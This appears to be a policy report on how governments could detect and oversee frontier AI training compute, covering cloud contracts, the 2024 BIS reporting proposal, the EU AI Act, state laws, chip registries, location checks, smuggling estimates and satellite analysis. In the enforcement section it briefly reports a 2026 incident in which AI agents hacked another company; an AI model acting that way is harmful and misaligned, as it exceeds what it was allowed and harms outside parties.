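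Anthropic will also remain a large cloud customer. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use all the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. The total is more than twice the rent for Anthropic Direct. The SpaceX agreements could add as much as $120.5 billion by 2029.

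OpenAI owns almost no hardware for now, though it is reportedly interested in investing in its own. Epoch AI lists eight data centres under the name "OpenAI Stargate", most of them still under construction, but Oracle owns five of them, the Japanese investor SoftBank two and the Emirati company G42 one.

### Why one provider sees only part of the work

Few suppliers can deliver as much capacity as a frontier developer wants, so developers use several at once. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available and says it has underestimated its needs in the past. A developer that runs short may rent capacity even while building its own. Using several suppliers also improves a developer's bargaining position, which matters to Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft could prioritize their own AI products.

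A developer can move work between the chips it has. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns jobs to four families of chips across different cloud companies. It treats these chips as "a single, shared resource", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and doesn't disclose how it divides them between training, research and serving customers. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026.

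Amazon is Anthropic's largest identifiable compute provider, but it sees only part of Anthropic's computing. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, supplied between 500,000 and 700,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic also rented other chips from Amazon, but Amazon had no access to what Anthropic ran on Google's machines.

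Pooling the providers' records could in principle solve this for Anthropic, which rents nearly all its compute, but not for Meta, which rented less than a tenth of its laboratory's capacity. Suppose a developer used 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model on its own cluster and 5 × 10^25 on rented chips for reinforcement learning. The model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but all the providers' records would show only 5 × 10^25. A provider might reasonably conclude that its customer was well below a threshold of 10^26.

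### Runs above 10^26 FLOP

Counting these runs by type of hardware requires knowing each run's size, where it took place and the terms on which the developer held the site. Epoch AI has limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, when runs of this size would have become more common. It knows who uses many of the largest sites, but a site can run many jobs at once.

A site's capacity is also weak evidence of how many training runs it hosts. Fairwater Atlanta has the equivalent of 769,000 H100s. The whole site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in less than four days, using 16-bit formats at 40% utilisation. Its users could have carried out dozens of such runs in a year, or none if they used the chips for experiments and serving customers.

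A rough substitute is to assume that the runs were distributed in proportion to the five developers' capacity at the end of 2025. For the middle row of the table, this means adding up the capacity of the four rented sites where Epoch AI lists OpenAI or Anthropic as the only user: New Carlisle, Abilene, Amazon's site in Mississippi and Microsoft's Project Osmium.

| Arrangement | Capacity (million H100 equivalents) | Share |
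|---|---|---|
| Owned by the developer or its parent | 3.0 | About half |
| Rented site with one listed user | 1.1 | Just under a fifth |
| Other rental | 2.0 | About a third |

The two kinds of rental are hard to separate. A site with one listed user may not be leased exclusively to that user, and OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on contracts of several years, so much of the last row is also long-term. The proportions for training may also differ, because very large runs are better suited to big campuses than to scattered rentals, while developers can serve customers from almost anywhere. Given these doubts and the range of 36% to 70% for ownership, a reasonable guess is that between a third and two-thirds of the runs above 10^26 FLOP used hardware owned by the developer or its parent.

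This guess covers only American developers, but the 2024 identification proposal was about foreign customers. Epoch AI (2026) says it began with US companies mainly because it knows that part of the industry better. An estimate for Chinese and European developers would require at least a list of the clusters they own and a record of what they rent abroad.

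## Reports required of cluster owners and model developers

A government can also require reports from anyone who has a large cluster or trains a large model, whether or not the developer rents its machines. BIS proposed such a rule in September 2024. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that impose duties on developers of large models.

### The 2024 cluster-reporting proposal

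Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing dual-use foundation models had to describe their training, security and safety test results. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. An owner therefore had to report a cluster even without plans to train a model on it.

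The 2024 cluster-reporting proposal would have turned this instruction into a permanent rule. According to the text in the Federal Register (2024), a "covered U.S. person" would have to notify BIS if it did either of two things, or planned to do so within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations, for any AI model
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines are connected by data-centre networking of more than 300 gigabits per second

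Neither condition requires a customer, so a developer with its own chips in its own building would report both the cluster and the training run. In colocation, the tenant would report the cluster because it acquired the chips. If a financing company buys a cluster and leases it to a developer, both would apparently report it, because the financing company acquired the cluster and the developer came into possession of it. If a developer rents from a cloud company, the cloud company would report the cluster and the developer would report the run. BIS could then check one company's report against the other's, which it could not do when an owner-operator files both.

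The definition of a covered US person includes US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and individuals located in the United States. A Chinese developer that owned a site in Texas through a Delaware subsidiary would have to report it, although the 2024 identification proposal and the November 2026 rule impose no requirements on such an owner. The definition is less clear about American hardware abroad. It includes a US company's foreign branches but does not mention foreign subsidiaries, so a cluster in Norway might not have to be reported if a Norwegian subsidiary owned it.

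BIS's proposal also changes the definition of a cluster. Until the department set its own conditions, the order counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" with links above 100 gigabits per second. The proposal drops the requirement of a single data centre, so an owner could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over two neighbouring buildings. But its higher networking figure excludes some clusters the order would have counted, such as those with 200-gigabit links. It is also unclear whether the figure applies to a single link or to all of a server's links together, so a server with eight 200-gigabit connections could be counted at either 200 or 1,600 gigabits per second.

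### What BIS would learn, and when

Notifications would be due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each would list the activities planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to resubmit any incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

The questions would have to cover the company's training activities, who owns and possesses the trained parameters, how the company protects both, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The list omits a cluster's location and computing power, even though the order required them. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list is a minimum, but the proposal did not clearly require owners to disclose where their machines are.

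A developer that plans a large run six months ahead would report it well before it starts, but one that plans at shorter notice might not report it until the run is nearly over. Suppose a developer decides on 20 April to begin a 90-day run on 1 May. Its next notification is due on 15 July, two weeks before the run ends. If BIS sends its questions the same day, the answers are due on 14 August, after the model is finished. BIS asked for comments on how often companies should report. A duty to notify BIS before any qualifying run starts would have solved this problem.

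After a notification, a company with nothing further to report would have to affirm this in each of the next seven quarters. It could then stop until it had a new activity to report. This would help in overseeing owners, because a company that had reported once could not start another large run over the next 21 months without either reporting it or making a false statement to the government.

The reporting duties of a company that simply keeps its cluster are less clear. The order applied to anyone who "possesses" a cluster, while the proposed regulation refers to "coming into possession", which happens once. Under a literal reading, an owner could report its purchase, file seven affirmations and then stop reporting while still running 100,000 chips. In the preamble, however, BIS says companies must keep reporting for as long as they meet the requirements, so it probably intended a stricter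 rule than the one it wrote.

### Why BIS relied on a defence law

BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president ensure American industry can supply the national defence. The act authorises the president to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to study what industry can produce. It also allows inspection of a company's records, premises and property. President Obama's Executive Order 13603 had already delegated the power to demand information to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

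To use this law, BIS had to explain why training AI models concerns the defence industry. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. The government therefore needs to know how many companies can produce such models, and whether the models are reliable enough for defence use and secure against theft or sabotage. BIS also argued that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who use AI, for example to develop weapons.

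The first part of this argument is a fairly ordinary reason for an industrial survey, and it supports counting clusters and developers. The last part is harder to distinguish from an argument for general safety regulation. Almost any dangerous technology could help an adversary, so by that reasoning the government could demand test results from companies that have never sold anything to the military. A developer would have had a better case against the questions about red-teaming than against reporting its hardware.

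The act does not let BIS forbid a training run under this power, and it requires BIS to keep the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully fails to provide required information commits a crime and faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be unlikely to deter a company that had spent a billion dollars on chips, but the risk of prison would presumably matter to its executives.

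BIS had used the same authority on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this survey a pilot. Companies that had answered it fully would only have had to report changes. Although BIS had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, its estimate of how many companies exceeded the thresholds still ranged from zero to 15. It expected new respondents to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on their reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

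The proposal has had no legal effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed and not enacted. President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction to write the rule, but the power to collect information under the Defense Production Act does not depend on that order. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also kept the survey programme it meant to use. Its August 2025 application to extend the programme, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, gives an estimate of 28,000 respondents. As long as Congress keeps renewing the power, a future administration could send cluster owners a questionnaire without a new law.

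### How large a cluster has to be

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals 100 exaflops, as Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) puts it. BIS counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is also how chip makers count, and it excludes the sparsity shortcut. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic on this basis, so the threshold is about 100,000 H100s:

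10^20 operations per second ÷ 10^15 operations per second per chip = 100,000 chips

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of exactly this size would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The proposal does not specify a number format, and the choice makes a large difference. Developers increasingly train in 8-bit formats, so BIS could reasonably have argued that the "theoretical maximum" for AI training is the 8-bit speed.

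| Chip and number format | Chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 100,000 | 125 megawatts |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,000 | 63 megawatts |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 25,000 | 63 megawatts |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5,700 | 14 megawatts |

The power figures use the earlier ratios of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s and 100 megawatts for 40,000 Rubin chips. The H100 figures leave out networking, storage and cooling.

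xAI's Colossus 1 shows how much could depend on the format. The site had 100,000 chips in operation in September 2024, the month of the proposal. If all of them were H100s, their exact 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second adds up to 9.9 × 10^19, about 1% below the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same cluster would have been at almost twice the threshold. xAI would have had to report any plan to enlarge it in either case, but a company that was content with its cluster could have argued that it had nothing to report.

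The more serious problem is that the two thresholds don't match. A cluster of 33,000 H100s, a third of the reportable size, can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 87 days at 40% utilisation, which is within the normal length of a large training run. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, even on the 8-bit reading, so the government would learn about the run only if the developer reported it. In a year, a cluster just below the threshold could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a dozen reportable runs.

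BIS could have closed most of this gap with a threshold of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, equivalent to 20,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A smaller cluster would need more than 64% utilisation to finish a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is well above what Meta or ByteDance achieved. More companies would have had to report, including some that never train large models, but BIS would have had a list of the hardware capable of such a run and could have asked the owners how they were using it.

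An owner could also divide its hardware. Two groups of 60,000 H100s would each stay below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic if the connection between them was slower than 300 gigabits per second. A training run across both would probably lose some speed, but engineers already have strong commercial reasons to reduce that loss, because few sites have enough power for the largest clusters. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) criticised the proposal for relying on computing thresholds at all. But the amount of hardware seems the best trigger for the hardware report.

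### Notification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning the developer that places the model on the EU market. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate computing power long before a large run starts, the duty will often arise before training is complete.

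The threshold is a tenth of the American one. A developer would reach it in nine days with 32,000 H100s, or in 90 days with 3,200. Meta's Llama 3 run, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was well above it but would not have been reportable under the BIS proposal. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model that nobody has notified it about.

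Besides submitting the notification, developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation includes the computation used in training, how long training took and how much energy it consumed. An official can use the formula for the size of a run to check whether these figures are consistent. But the act's list does not include the data centre's address or the name of the hardware's owner.

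The Commission can demand further information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, more than the $173 million cost of renting 32,000 H100s for a 90-day run at the prices assumed earlier.

The EU notification duty applies to models placed on the EU market, wherever they were trained. A company that trains a model on its own cluster in Texas and sells access in France has to notify the Commission. If it uses the model only for its own research in the United States, it generally does not. The BIS proposal would have covered that training run too, because it applied whether or not the developer released the model.

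### The three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. The Act applies whether or not the developer owns the hardware.

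"Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework every year that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the framework must also cover the security of unreleased parameters and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. About every three months, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use.

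All frontier developers, large or not, must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses and limitations, and the results of risk assessments. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

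Nothing in this list requires a developer to announce that a training run has begun, and the law does not require it to disclose where the run takes place or on whose machines. A developer with little revenue has especially little to report. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors, spends most of it on its own cluster, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps the model for internal research. The start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to produce a framework or quarterly summaries. Because it does not deploy the model, it does not have to produce a transparency report either. It would have to contact the state only after a critical safety incident.

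New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law, with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

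Illinois has enacted SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. This consensus concerns how developers manage risk and does not revive the hardware reporting duty in Executive Order 14110.

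| Measure | Trigger | What officials receive, and when | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Hardware or location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cluster-reporting proposal (not in force) | Run above 10^26, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Quarterly notification, then answers within 30 days | BIS | $10,000 fine or one year in prison | Cluster's existence; location only if BIS asks |
| EU AI Act | Model above 10^25, placed on the EU market | Notification within two weeks; documents on request | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Computation, training time and energy, but not location |
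| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal risk every three months | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Model above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | Registration; incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

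### Bills in Congress

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the beginning of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. The bill would not cover a company that owns a cluster but doesn't train such models.

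Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the department. An evaluator that found certain imminent risks would have 72 hours to report them. Evaluators would give the government a source of information besides the developer, but they would still depend on the developer to know which models exist.

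The framework behind Anthropic's draft also uses a better test of size. According to Baker Botts, it covers any developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with a $2 billion cluster and no revenue could meet the second condition, depending on how much of its hardware counts as research spending.

The prospects for any of these proposals are uncertain. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring reports bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of new laws hard to predict. California may act sooner. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight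 of developers.

### Enforcement so far

There is little experience with these reporting requirements. BIS keeps its survey answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether every company replied in 2024 or whether BIS checked the answers. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York's law has yet to take effect.

California has the longest record among the states, but its AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the law's first major test, a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, theft of a model's parameters or a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury.

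Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the narrower law a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required operators of clusters above 10^20 operations per second to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. SB 53 omitted this requirement, although the requirement would have changed nothing for an owner-operator.

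California is also still deciding whom SB 53 covers in practice, one of the implementation choices listed in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an approach that originated in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), in which the state trusts developers to design their own safeguards and then verifies their claims. Officials have more difficulty checking a training run that nobody has mentioned than verifying a claim about a model they know of.

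### Developers that do not report

All these duties depend first on what the developer chooses to disclose. An owner-operator has no compute provider whose records officials could check, so if it doesn't report a run, officials must find the run themselves before they can enforce anything. BIS's survey had the same limit because it went only to companies BIS had already identified.

Defenders of self-reporting can reply that a large company cannot keep such a secret for long, because auditors examine its accounts, investors ask how it has spent their money, and hundreds of employees know what it is training. This argument is partly persuasive, since a cluster of 32,000 H100s would cost about $1.28 billion on the earlier assumptions, and no competent auditor would overlook it.

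But an auditor checks whether the company owns the chips and has valued them properly, not how many FLOP it used on one model. Auditors also have no general duty to tell BIS or a state office about an unreported run. Anthropic's prospectus gives a figure for its leases and cloud contracts but not for the share of its computing that goes to training. A private company with a few wealthy backers does not have to publish even the lease and contract figures.

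Employees are more likely to know about a particular run, and the law could make better use of them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The main protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre technician who notices 30,000 unreported chips would probably not qualify, and might not know that anyone had a duty to report them. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS create a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. The channel would have cost BIS very little and given it at least one source besides the company.

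The reply also depends on the kind of company. OpenAI and its American competitors want investors to know how much computing power they have, and they gain little by hiding it from officials. The BIS report would have been confidential and cheap to prepare, and BIS could not have used it to stop a training run, so most such companies would probably have complied. Someone training on smuggled chips, or for a foreign military, has much stronger reasons to stay silent and faces fewer auditors. Even a company doing nothing illegal might stay silent if it expected a report to bring unwelcome questions about safety.

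Higher penalties would help only if officials had a reasonable chance of detecting a violation. If that chance were one in ten, a developer risking California's maximum penalty of $1 million would face an expected cost of $100,000 per violation, about 0.06% of the cost of renting 32,000 H100s for a 90-day run. Even if the developer were certain to pay the full $1 million, that would be less than 1% of the rent. The EU's maximum would deter a company with large revenues, but for the start-up with no revenue it would be €15 million, less than 1% of the money it raised.

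## Finding owned hardware from sales records, power use and satellite images

A developer that reports nothing still has to buy, power and cool its chips. Each of these leaves evidence with somebody else, which an authority could use to find a large cluster without the owner's help.

### What chip makers and sellers know

Chip sellers can identify their buyers much as compute providers identify their customers, and there are few sellers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how narrow the supply chain is. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging these chips use. An authority could count almost every new AI chip by monitoring a small number of factories.

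Counting chips from the factory would be better than counting them from the first sale. Google, the largest known owner of AI computing power, designs its own chips and installs many of them in its own data centres, so there may be no outside buyer to identify.

Outsiders can already trace most AI chips to a company. Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide (apparently in H100 equivalents), of which 15.7 million have a known owner. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

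However, a company's name doesn't show where its chips are, and none of the US measures described so far requires sellers to report domestic sales. The monthly export reports cover shipments to particular countries. BIS could probably demand customer lists from chip makers under the Defense Production Act, which it has already used to survey AI developers.

### A chip registry

A registry would record each chip individually. Koopmanschap and Barten find some form of chip location registry in seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that they compare. It could work like this:

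1. **Manufacture.** The factory gives each chip a serial number and enters it in the registry. Officials compare the entries with the factory's output.
2. **First buyer.** This is often a company that builds servers, so it has to record which chips went into which server and who bought it. The final buyer gives its beneficial owners and the address of the site. If a financing company buys the chips, the registry also needs the name of the developer that will run them.
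3. **Resale or removal.** The old and new owners both report the change. The old owner stays responsible until the new one confirms, which gives it a reason to file.
4. **Retirement.** The owner returns a broken chip or proves that it has been destroyed.

The last step, checking chips reported as broken, is easy to neglect. Suppose an owner of 32,000 Rubin chips writes off 6% of them as broken. That is 1,920 chips, slightly more than the 1,800 that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days using 8-bit formats. If officials accepted the owner's word, the owner could remove a reportable amount of working computing power from the registry.

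Officials would look for unreported clusters by adding up chips by owner and address and checking for large totals. Shell companies would make this harder, as they do in banking. The registry would also start with a backlog of millions of chips already in use, but these would soon make up a smaller share of the world's computing power. If that computing power tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, a registry that recorded only new chips from January would cover about two-thirds of the total by December.

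### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A registry entry records where a chip should be. One way to check this without a visit is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore, needs at least 3 milliseconds to respond, while a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, needs at least 38. If the response arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying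 the response, but can't make it seem closer because the signal can't travel any faster.

The method gives only a chip's approximate area. It can usually distinguish Malaysia from China, but it works poorly near a border and cannot show whether 32,000 chips are in one building. It also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could respond from somewhere else. A chip that doesn't respond may be missing, broken or disconnected.

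### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

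Besides signal delay, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) permits periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination, and periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department may choose just one of these mechanisms. She adds that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived.

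Accounts differ on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But NVIDIA had announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of them, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

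The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the other main objection, that location checks could give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, reply that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch, or a geofence that disables a chip outside a permitted area. This addresses the fear that Washington could turn off customers' chips, but it doesn't fully answer the security objection, because attackers can try to exploit any software that responds to outside messages.

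By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

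Even if the act becomes law, it will not reveal most owner-operators. It doesn't apply to chips that a developer buys and keeps in the United States. A Japanese company with 32,000 H100s in Osaka could train any model on them and still pass every check, as long as the chips stayed there.

### How many chips go missing

Smuggling to China is the best available test of how well sales records track hardware when a buyer wants to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

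The figure combines two estimates of the same quantity. The first starts with indictments and news reports about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for claims that may be false or overstated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds the chips that buyers import without a middleman. Its median is about 700,000.

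Estimates of the share of smuggling that is discovered are mostly guesses. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. For the same number of known cases, a 10% discovery rate implies eight times as many total cases as an 80% rate.

Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS (2025) made one for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025.

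| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement is only partly reassuring, because Epoch AI's black-market calculation also relies heavily on CNAS. Customs records provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it doesn't show which chips the servers contained.

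The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows what an inventory can add to sales records. According to news reports that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A registry with regular inventories would have alerted officials to the difference but would not have explained it. Nobody has established that the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China.

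Inspections can also miss a diversion. One broker's $120 million order was so large that NVIDIA required its staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of smuggling cases.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so sales records seem to be accurate for the great majority of chips. That 3% would still be enough for 20 clusters of 32,000 H100s, although much of the trade reported in China consists of orders for a few hundred chips at a time. The records should be more accurate for American developers, which can buy chips legally.

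### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Once the chips are running, satellite images of the building provide evidence of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

Cooling is the most useful for measuring capacity, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, then estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Two formulas give the site's power:

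power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = power for computing equipment × peak overhead for the building

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Unless there is better information, the building's peak overhead is assumed to be 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

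According to product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate from satellite images. Epoch AI's results fell between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, but it had adjusted the model using some of those values. This range is consistent with its expectation that most of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon data centres that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

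Permits help check the images. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application often gives their number and size and may include blueprints and the owner's name. Gas turbines need such a permit too, so a site that generates its own power still leaves records. Epoch AI's six sources for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

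Other organisations use similar evidence. SemiAnalysis, for example, sells a data centre model based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An authority could go further than these organisations by asking power companies for their customers' connection requests and meter readings.

To convert power into computing, the analyst must know the chip type. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from the company's recent purchases, assuming about three months between sale and use. The estimate then also depends on sales records, and is weakest when nobody has traced the owner's purchases.

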